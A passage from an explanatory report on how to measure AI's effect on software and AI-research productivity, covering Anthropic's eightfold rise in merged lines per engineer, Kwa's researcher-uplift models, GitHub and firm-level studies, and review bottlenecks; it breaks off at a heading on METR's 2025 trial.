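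Amodei's own estimates suggest that AI's share of the code can be much larger than the productivity gain. He told Patel in February 2026 that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Around that earlier date, he said that Claude was writing 70% to 90% of Anthropic's code. Both figures are rough, and the speed-up covers more than coding, but they are not contradictory. Patel gave the example of compilers, which already write all the lines that a computer actually runs, although nobody measures their contribution to productivity by that percentage.

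Despite these problems, Greenblatt thinks the share of merged lines may be worth tracking because it has some predictive value and is easier to measure than the total speed-up. A company can calculate the share from its records, but measuring the speed-up requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI. He wants Anthropic to publish the share somewhere more formal than an interview, such as the system card for a new model, and to explain what it includes. If the counting and attribution rules stay the same, a rise from a few percent to more than 80% shows roughly when AI began writing most of the code, though not how much time this saved.

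The share of code written by AI becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. At 50%, AI writes one line for every handwritten line, and at 90% it writes nine. If AI then writes ten times as much while the amount of handwritten code stays the same, the share rises only from 90% to 99%. Once people stop writing code by hand, the share stays at 100% however much AI's output grows. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the percentage had lost its relevance at Google and that the company now tracks productivity and quality.

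## Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines merged per engineer

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount of code per engineer has no upper limit, unlike AI's share of a company's code, which can't exceed 100%. The company presented the increase as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. Estimates of what the increase means for a researcher's total output range from about 1.6 times to nearly 3 times.

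### How Anthropic counted

Lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. Growth sped up in 2026 as the models worked on their own for longer. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts the figure at 2.5 times the earlier level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI probably caused most of the rise, since other changes at Anthropic before 2025 had not moved the number.

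Anthropic's article compares 2026 with 2024 in the main text and with 2021 to 2025 in the introduction. The difference is small. If output was flat through 2024 and then climbed steadily to 2.5 times that level during 2025, the five-year average would be about 1.15 times the 2024 level, and an eightfold rise over 2024 would be about a sevenfold rise over that average.

The phrase "typical engineer" is more misleading, because according to Kwa the figure is a mean, the total code divided by the number of contributors. Suppose ten engineers each merged 100 lines a day in 2024. If nine of them now merge 300 and the tenth merges 5,300, the mean has risen eightfold, but the typical engineer's output has only tripled.

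Anthropic counts anyone who authored code in the previous twelve months as an active contributor. Suppose a company has 50 engineers who each merge 100 lines a day and 50 other employees who merge almost nothing. The average is about 50 lines. If the occasional contributors stop, they drop out of the count a year later and the average rises to 100, although nobody is writing more. The average could also fall, because AI makes it easier for employees such as salespeople to contribute a little code. Kwa thinks changes in who counts as a contributor are unlikely to explain much of the rise.

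Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Its figure for AI's share of merged code, more than 80%, suggests one possible reason. If the share was 80% and both figures cover the same code, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the total lines merged per engineer in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct Claude are unlikely to be typing more code than they did then, so some of those lines are probably automatically generated files or code Claude wrote that wasn't attributed to it, which add to the count with little human effort.

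The amount of code has probably grown further since June. Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. These figures count changes across the whole company, so they can't be used to update the number of lines per engineer. Anthropic also seems to be comparing an average with a peak. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that the company's chart shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Between late May and mid-July, the company also replaced pull requests with change requests in a new review system, and a change request may be larger or smaller than a pull request. But most of the growth came after that switch, from a level of 6,000 to 8,000 merges per weekday, so the change of unit can't explain all of it.

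### Amdahl's law

As a formula, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when one part of a job speeds up. If coding takes a fraction b of the time and AI makes it g times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − b) + b/g)

Suppose an experiment takes a researcher 40 hours, 20 of them writing code and 20 deciding what to test, reading the results and discussing them with colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the whole experiment takes 22.5, so the researcher is 1.78 times as fast overall.

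The line count in this example also rises only 1.78 times, because each experiment needs as much code as before. Even instant coding would only double it. If Anthropic's engineers used to spend half their time coding, they can't have merged eight times as many lines just by coding faster on the same projects. Either AI also made the rest of their work much faster, or they merged more code relative to their other work. They may have put more code into each project, taken on projects that are mostly code, or merged longer code for the same purpose.

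Anthropic cited Amdahl's law in June, when human code review had become a bottleneck. By October it described coding as "no longer the bottleneck" and had turned its attention to the systems that store, build and test its code, which it had designed for the pace at which people work.

### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise had increased researchers' total output, a quantity called researcher uplift. An uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast. This is better than having three times as many researchers, who would have to divide up the work and coordinate. The concept is demanding. For example, the median estimate in Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey was a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains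 that, read literally, this means the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no such AI but did four hours of work in every hour.

Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas production function, the simplest formula economists use for output that needs more than one input:

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. Kwa then assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so its amount stays the same. If code grows by a factor M, the other work cancels when we divide the new output by the old, and the uplift is

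U = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. An eightfold rise in code is three doublings, each of which raises output by 41%.

This is much higher than the 1.78 from Amdahl's law because the researcher no longer needs a fixed amount of code per experiment. Extra code is useful even when the other work hasn't grown, although each addition is worth less than the one before. For example, a researcher might test five ideas instead of spending a day deciding which is best.

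### Substitutes and complements

Nobody knows how well code can replace other research work, so Kwa repeats the calculation with a more general formula. It includes the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high if one input can easily replace the other, as margarine replaces butter. It is low if the inputs are complements, like left and right shoes. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. For other values,

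U = (b × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − b)^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

where g is the factor by which AI raises the code a researcher writes per hour. Outsiders don't know g, but given M = 8 they can solve the two equations for g and U. The table converts Kwa's results into a 40-hour week, of which researchers spent 20 hours coding before AI.

| σ | Code per hour, compared with before | Hours spent coding | Researcher uplift |
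|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 7 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 20 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 33 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 38 | 3.07 |

When σ is 0.5, researchers write 23 times as much code per hour but code for 7 hours a week instead of 20, and spend the other 13 on the work that now limits their progress. When σ is 2, they write 4.8 times as much per hour and code for 33 hours. Both cases yield eight times as much code, and the uplift is nearly the same. Kwa rejects values of σ well below 0.5 because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than an hour or two a week on code.

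The estimate is stable because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a better substitute for other work, any given gain in coding speed is worth more. But researchers will also have moved more of their time into coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the eightfold rise. Near σ = 1, raising σ by one unit changes the natural logarithm of the uplift by about

b(1 − b) × ((ln M)²/2 − ln M)

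The second factor is zero when ln M is 2, so σ matters least when M is e², or about 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to this value, and the factor there is only 0.08. Multiplying by b(1 − b), which is 0.25, gives 0.02, a change of about 2% in the uplift.

At σ = 0, code and other work are perfect complements, so researchers need them in fixed proportions, as in the Amdahl example. Code output then can't grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − b), which is 2 when b is 0.5. Kwa concludes that an eightfold rise rules out perfect complements. That follows if researchers use their time well and the new lines are worth as much as the old ones. Someone confident that code and other research work are strong complements could instead use the same equations to conclude that many of the new lines add little to research.

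Kwa also considers that AI may help less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between high-stakes and low-stakes code, an eightfold rise in Kwa's model means that AI makes them 23 times as fast on low-stakes code and 2.8 times as fast on high-stakes code, and the uplift is 2.49. Other divisions that Kwa finds plausible give uplifts of 2.33 to 2.66. Kwa's overall estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

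### The share of time spent coding

The result is robust to σ but not to b, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. An eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 1.87 if b is 0.3, exactly 2 if b is one third, and 3.48 if b is 0.6. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about b and keeps it at 0.5 for simplicity. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divided their time in 2024.

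Anthropic's line count covers product engineers as well as researchers. If product engineers merged most of the additional code, research would have sped up less than the company-wide average suggests. Kwa acknowledges this but assumes the gain isn't concentrated outside research.

### Longer code for the same job

Dividing M by the growth in the length of useful code corrects for AI using more lines than a person would to do the same thing. The best available evidence of this growth comes from METR's early-2025 trial, which let open-source developers use AI on a randomly chosen subset of issues. Kwa compared the lines added on both kinds of issue by the ten developers who completed both. Their pull requests were 1.22 to 2.57 times as long when they could use AI (95% confidence interval).

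At the low end of this range, the eightfold rise becomes 6.6-fold and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.56. At the high end, the rise becomes 3.1-fold and the uplift is 1.76. Kwa's rough central estimate is that the code was 1.83 times as long, which leaves a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of 2.09. An ordinary amount of extra length therefore brings the estimate down to about 2. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift ranges from 1.84 to 2.08.

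The trial is a weak guide to Anthropic in 2026, because it involved few developers and much older models. Kwa doubts that length explains more than about half of the rise, mainly because of when the rise happened. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output stood at 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose 3.2-fold in six months, although newer models don't seem to write much longer code than the ones before them. Even if the whole rise up to the end of 2025 had been padding, the later rise alone would give an uplift of 1.79.

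This is a good argument against a large effect from the models' coding style, but it is less convincing if people have changed how they use the models. Kwa concedes that once AI makes coding very fast, researchers may no longer have time to read the code, which could become even longer.

### Code of little value

Engineers also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. Kwa lists examples from METR, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. In a survey on AI use at work, METR (2026) tried to separate speed uplift, the gain in raw speed, from value uplift, which accounts for how much the work is worth.

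In one of Anthropic's own examples, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were clearly useful, but before AI nobody at the company had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of output would therefore exaggerate their value.

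Such code still has some value. Kwa reasons that most people at METR are less than 25 times as fast with AI on tasks like these. If they choose sensibly and still do these tasks, work that would take an hour by hand must be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of ordinary coding. Otherwise they would do the ordinary coding instead.

Nate Rush commented on a draft of Kwa's note that these discounts could together undo its conclusion. Rush agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had put too much weight on one metric. Suppose AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains has very little value. The rise in useful code is then

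8 / 1.5 / 2 = 2.67

and the uplift is the square root of 2.67, or about 1.6. The table shows how this combines with uncertainty about b.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift if useful code rose 8 times | Uplift if it rose 4.4 times | Uplift if it rose 2.67 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 | 1.56 | 1.34 |
| 40% | 2.30 | 1.80 | 1.48 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 2.09 | 1.63 |
| 60% | 3.48 | 2.42 | 1.80 |

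The uplift is also more sensitive to σ when M is 2.67, because M is no longer close to e². With b at 0.5, the uplift is 1.78 when σ is 0.5 and 1.50 when σ is 2. Both values are below 2, so Rush's objection doesn't depend on how well code substitutes for other work.

Kwa replies that the production function already gives diminishing returns to code, so the model predicts some low-value code, and only an excess over that amount calls for a further discount. Rush's figures also value half of the code at nothing. If that half were worth 20% as much as other code, the upper end of what Kwa considers for barely useful code, the rise would be 3.2-fold and the uplift 1.79. Kwa also argues that AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22, and Rush's from 1.63 to 1.86. To bring Rush's estimate back to 2,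 AI would have to make the other work 1.5 times as productive.

Kwa writes that an uplift below 2 would require "very large effects" from at least one of these problems. In the simplest version of the model, smaller effects would be enough. The uplift is below 2 if useful code rose less than fourfold, and the eightfold rise in lines merged shrinks to fourfold if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and a quarter of what remains is worthless. Those numbers are guesses, but neither is extreme. The eightfold figure is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers get substantially more done with AI, but weak evidence that they get more than twice as much done.

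Giving people a fixed task avoids most of these problems because researchers can measure the result instead of the code. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) had participants speed up a training script with one of two Claude models. Participants with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. But the pilot compared two models, so it can't replace Kwa's estimate of the gain over working without AI.

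### Time spent on the wrong work

Kwa's equations assume that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. They may not, because coding with an agent can be fun, a company may encourage it, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

Suppose AI makes a researcher five times as fast at coding, and the researcher enjoys it so much that they code for 32 hours a week instead of 20. Code output rises by a factor of 5 × 32/20, or 8, but the time for other work falls from 20 hours to 8, which is 0.4 times what it was. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, the research uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.4, or 1.79. If the researcher had kept coding for 20 hours, code output would have risen only fivefold, but the research uplift would have been higher, at 2.24.

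Kwa suggests checking how Anthropic's staff now spend their time. This would help, but the answer could be ambiguous. If they spend 80% of their week coding, code may be a good substitute for other work, in which case the uplift is about 2.9, or they may be neglecting the other work, in which case it is 1.8. To tell these apart, someone would have to find out whether the other work is now holding up the research.

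### Researcher uplift and the pace of research

Even a correct figure for researcher uplift would overstate how much faster research is going, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and many tests involve training a model. If researchers become three times as fast but the company gets no additional chips, they will spend more time waiting for results or run smaller experiments.

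Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that the pace of research depends on the two inputs roughly as follows:

pace = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power unchanged, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would make the pace of progress 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Rush's uplift of 1.63 would make it 1.31 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, the level named in its safety policy. Kwa points out that this is consistent with an uplift above 2, since uplift and the overall pace of progress are different measures.

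Kwa doesn't find the lower number reassuring, because computing power is tripling every year. By the same formula, that makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if AI's help stays the same. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling.

One can also work backwards from the pace of progress to researcher uplift. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much researcher uplift AI would have to provide to cause a doubling. Models improve partly because companies train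 them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally for finding better methods, so the uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.

Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times. Both figures are far above Kwa's 2.5, but they are for the autumn, after several new models and a large rise in merged changes. Cotra is also asking about the improvement of models as a whole, which needs a larger uplift than doubling research output alone.

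More computing power for experiments would reduce the uplift that Cotra's argument requires. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace, but labour would have to rise 3.5 times to do so alone. Tadepalli estimates that, after allowing for the extra chips, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. To settle this, outsiders need to know how Anthropic divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report this, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

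## Whether more code led to more released software

Kwa's estimates use a formula to convert lines of code into output. Two studies from 2026 instead counted output directly at later stages, such as finished tasks, releases and downloads. One studied individual developers on GitHub and the other studied whole companies. In both, AI increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

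### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on the use of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, work through a task and then open a pull request.

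Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. They went back a year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 8 while the matched developer goes from 4 to 3.6, the adopter's output has doubled and the other's has fallen by 10%, so the estimated effect is 110%.

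The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
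| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up the separate effects of the three tools. The researchers didn't follow one group from no AI to all three. The best-known result, a 180% rise in commits, is the sum of 36%, 109% and 34%. The autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted it in 2022. The 30% rise in releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

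These figures are also averages of individual gains, so a developer who goes from one commit to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter gained 62%. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier commits gives an increase in total commits of about 70%, compared with the published average of 109%.

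To test whether busy periods still explained part of the effect, the researchers repeated the analysis for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that busy periods could add. The Docker test also partly addresses another weakness of the design, which is that a comparison with the previous year would count anything else that raised everyone's output between the two years as an effect of AI.

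The release figures are less certain than the rest. A percentage gain is undefined for someone who starts from zero, so the analysis includes only developers who had already been publishing releases. For Claude Code, that was 2,800 of the 17,346 adopters. This excludes anyone who published a first program thanks to AI. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and for Codex were close to zero.

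### Why the gain shrinks at each stage

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Turning edited files into a sensible commit, for example, takes some thought however quickly the edits arrived. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor

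G = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage delivers 1% more, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the previous stage's output and human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. The low σ means that the previous stage's output and human effort are strong complements. The next table applies the formula stage by stage, first to the measured 228% rise in lines of code and then to an unlimited supply of code.

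| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain in the model | Gain in the model with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9%, a limit like the one in Amdahl's law. Autocomplete already achieves nearly all of that increase. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with the stages after code writing.

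The researchers call the model highly stylised and its parameters suggestive. It fits two parameters to five measurements and assumes that people don't move their time to the stages where work piles up. Kwa thought values of σ well below 0.5 were implausible for Anthropic's researchers, but Kwa's σ describes how well code replaces other research work, so the two estimates don't directly conflict.

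### New apps and their users

GitHub data show what developers publish but not whether anybody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, excluding those from large platform companies such as Apple and Google. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

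For the first three stores, the researchers added up the downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months, using ratings for iPhone apps because they had no download data. None of the totals rose. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings, meanwhile, rose from 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

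New apps could still benefit people without raising total use, if users switch to apps that suit them better. The researchers rule this out, arguing that better-suited apps would attract at least a modest audience. But the number of apps with an audience can rise even when their share of all new apps falls. If the number of new iPhone apps doubles and the share with at least ten ratings drops from 21% to 14%, a third more apps reach ten ratings. So some users may well have found apps that suit them better, although the data show no sign of a large benefit.

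### Finished work at 718 companies

App stores and public GitHub projects leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this kind of work using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They include GitHub activity, calendar events, AI tool use, and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work.

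The firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted it with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't. If code rose by 40% at the adopters and 10% at the others, they would attribute the difference of 30 percentage points to AI. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long a firm took over security checks, legal approval and small trials, which should have little to do with how fast it was growing. That is plausible, although a firm that approves new tools quickly may also improve quickly in other ways.

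AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had small effects. They raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured output by counting resolved Jira issues, which are tasks whose code has reached users, and resolved epics, which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. The count would miss a gain if each issue had become bigger, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average prediction didn't change.

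Firms could also have used AI to do the same work with fewer people, which would raise productivity without raising output. The researchers found no significant change in employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. They might therefore miss a 10% fall in the number of engineers, which would raise output per engineer by about 11% if output stayed the same.

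Chen and Stratton's 30% rise in lines is far smaller than the 741% that Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including employees who never used the agents, while Demirer and colleagues followed individual adopters in their GitHub study and weighted them equally, however active they were. The results for output are easier to reconcile. In the GitHub study, the percentage gain in releases from interactive agents was about a fifth of the gain in commits. At that ratio, a 20% gain in commits would mean a gain in output of about 4%, too small for Chen and Stratton to distinguish from zero.

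### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%, according to Ars Technica's account, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the study, reports that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, and that the average pull request didn't get bigger.

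In the study's model, AI changes both the amount of code that reaches reviewers and its quality. Suppose, for example, that a team opens 100 pull requests a month. Each takes an hour to review, and each one sent back for changes takes another hour. If 13 are sent back, the reviewers need 113 hours, which is all the time they have. The table applies the study's percentages to this team.

| | Before agents | 23% more pull requests | Also more revisions | Also 14% more reviewing time |
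|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 100 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| Share sent back | 13% | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Hours needed to review them all | 113 | 139 | 154 | 154 |
| Hours available | 113 | 113 | 113 | 129 |
| Pull requests finished | 100 | 100 | 90 | 103 |

If agents only add more pull requests, the team finishes as many as before and the rest wait for review. The company can solve this by assigning more reviewers. If the new code also needs more revisions, the team finishes fewer than before, and the extra reviewing time roughly offsets the loss. Chen and Stratton conclude that if poor quality is the cause, the solution would have to be better AI.

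These numbers are only an illustration, and the 49% increase in review time doesn't prove that review limits output. If every pull request takes three days to merge instead of two, work is finished a day later, but the amount finished each month stays the same. For review to keep output flat over many months, the review queue has to keep growing or developers have to abandon some of their changes. If neither is happening, each finished issue must now take more pull requests than before.

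Stricter review, as well as worse code, could explain the extra revisions. Pipeline Mag describes an interview from the study in which a junior engineer said that their company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. Reviewers under such a rule may send back code they would once have accepted. An early version of the study covered 500 companies, and Jellyfish summarised it as finding that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. That could still be true of the code that reaches users if reviewers are catching the problems.

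Other organisations have responded to the extra code by reviewing it less closely. At the company that ordered a doubling of pull requests, the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell by almost half. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers in 2,135 open-source projects from organisations that work on AI now write about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. At Chen and Stratton's firms, by contrast, comments per pull request rose by 35% while the size of pull requests stayed the same, so comments per line must have risen too. Firms that keep their review standards may see no gain in output. Relaxing those standards can let a firm merge far more code, but it may have to fix that code later.

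### Lag, bottleneck or low value

Both studies can be read as suggesting that output will catch up with code. The app store data cover barely a year of widespread agent use, and companies need time to change how they work. The tools are also improving. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. Interactive agents raised releases by twice as much as autocomplete did. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over later stages.

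Neither study covers the period of heaviest use. Most of the data in both studies end in March 2026. Agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub that month and more than 40% in September, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

Some newer figures show more finished work. Hyrax's *The Review Gap Is Now Measurable* (2026) reports data on 22,000 developers over two years from Faros AI, another company that sells tools for tracking engineers. Epics per developer rose by 66%, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant change. But incidents per pull request more than tripled, and 31% more changes were merged without review. The figures compare two periods without a control group, so other changes at these companies may explain part of the increases. They still suggest that some firms are finishing more features while accepting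 more failures.

A second reading is that something other than coding will keep limiting output. In companies it could be review, and in app stores it could be users' attention, since people have limited time to try new apps and search rankings have few places near the top. A better coding model can shorten the queue for review, but it can't give users more time. Developers' caution may be another limit. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits with AI code are less common in the 30 days before a release, and suggests that developers avoid AI when stability matters most.

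The additional work may also be worth less. Developers presumably built their most promising ideas before AI made the others easy enough to try. This would explain why more new apps attract almost no users, but competition for attention would also explain it, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which is responsible. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites figures from GitClear, a code analytics company, showing that developers produced about four times as much code with AI but delivered only about 10% more value. Even that gain is partly because stronger developers were more likely to use AI.

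Finally, releases may be a poor measure of output. A team that publishes monthly updates will still publish twelve a year if AI doubles the number of improvements in each one. This could hide a large gain in the GitHub study. The objection is weaker for Chen and Stratton's result, because they counted completed tasks and checked that the tasks hadn't grown. Their result is the better evidence that finished work lagged behind code up to March 2026. The reason for the lag is unclear, because the review data fit both a temporary backlog and a lasting limit.

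### What automated review could change

If human review is the limit, AI reviewers could remove that limit. In the example above, suppose an AI handled half of the 123 pull requests without human help. People would need about 77 hours to review the rest, well within the original 113, and the team could finish 23% more than it did before agents. But if the AI only adds comments and a person still has to read all the code, it may save very little time.

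Most firms in Chen and Stratton's data were closer to the second case. About 80% of them used some form of AI review by March 2026, but it produced only 23.3% of review comments and covered 10.8% of pull requests. Use has been growing fast. Osmani reports that GitHub's own AI reviewer has carried out more than 60 million reviews, ten times as many as less than a year earlier. But in Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, 76% of developers said they still could not verify AI code fast enough, although Sonar sells tools for this problem.

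Jellyfish tried an AI reviewer on its own engineers and reported that it doubled their output. Over 53 days in early 2026, the 18 engineers who used it averaged 38.2 pull requests each, compared with 18.4 for the 54 who didn't. But the users' pull requests averaged 268 lines and the others' 1,481. Multiplying the two figures gives about 10,200 lines per user and 27,300 per non-user, so the users were twice as productive measured by pull requests but less than half as productive measured by lines. Jellyfish says that the users changed how they shipped code rather than writing more of it, and warns that the two groups may have differed from the start.

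Small pull requests are easier to check, so this may have been a real improvement. To find out, Jellyfish would have to compare the finished features and later faults of the two groups. AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* also lacks this information. It describes a team that put its code through a ten-stage review by AI agents and merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months, which is fast, but it doesn't compare this with how much the team would have finished otherwise.

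### Choosing the stage for a milestone

According to the combined estimates in the first table, a forecast in early 2025 that AI would double the output of the developers who use it would have been right for lines, files, commits and pull requests, but wrong for projects and releases. Forecasters also can't use a fixed ratio to convert growth at an early stage of development into growth at a later one. In percentage terms, commits rose about 3.5 times as much as releases with autocomplete, and more than five times as much with interactive agents.

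Even counts from a single source can show opposite trends. Hyrax's *CI throughput up 59%, main-branch success at 70.8%* (2026) reports that average activity rose by 59% in a year on CircleCI, a service that runs automated tests on code changes for other companies. For the median team, activity rose by 15% on feature branches, where developers try out changes, but fell by 7% on the main branch, which holds the shared version of the code. A few very active teams probably account for much of the average increase.

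The right stage to measure depends on what the milestone is for. Lines or pull requests are enough to show how widely people use AI to write code. A claim that AI has sped up software development needs a count of finished work, ideally with a check on the size of that work like Chen and Stratton's. Because finished work appears later and depends on more people, such a milestone also needs a longer measurement period and a comparison group. Without these details, one forecaster could cite the record commits and pushes in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) as proof of a revolution, while another could cite the flat use of new apps as evidence that little has changed.

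## Measured and self-reported speedups in METR's studies

A randomised trial seems to avoid the problem of choosing what to count. Researchers list tasks, randomly choose the ones on which people may use AI, and time them all. If the tasks take an average of 80 minutes with AI and 100 without, AI has cut the time by 20%, however many lines or pull requests the work produced. Randomisation also helps keep busy periods from skewing the comparison, because a busy week is as likely to contain tasks with AI as tasks without it.

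METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. When it repeated the trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### The 2025 trial

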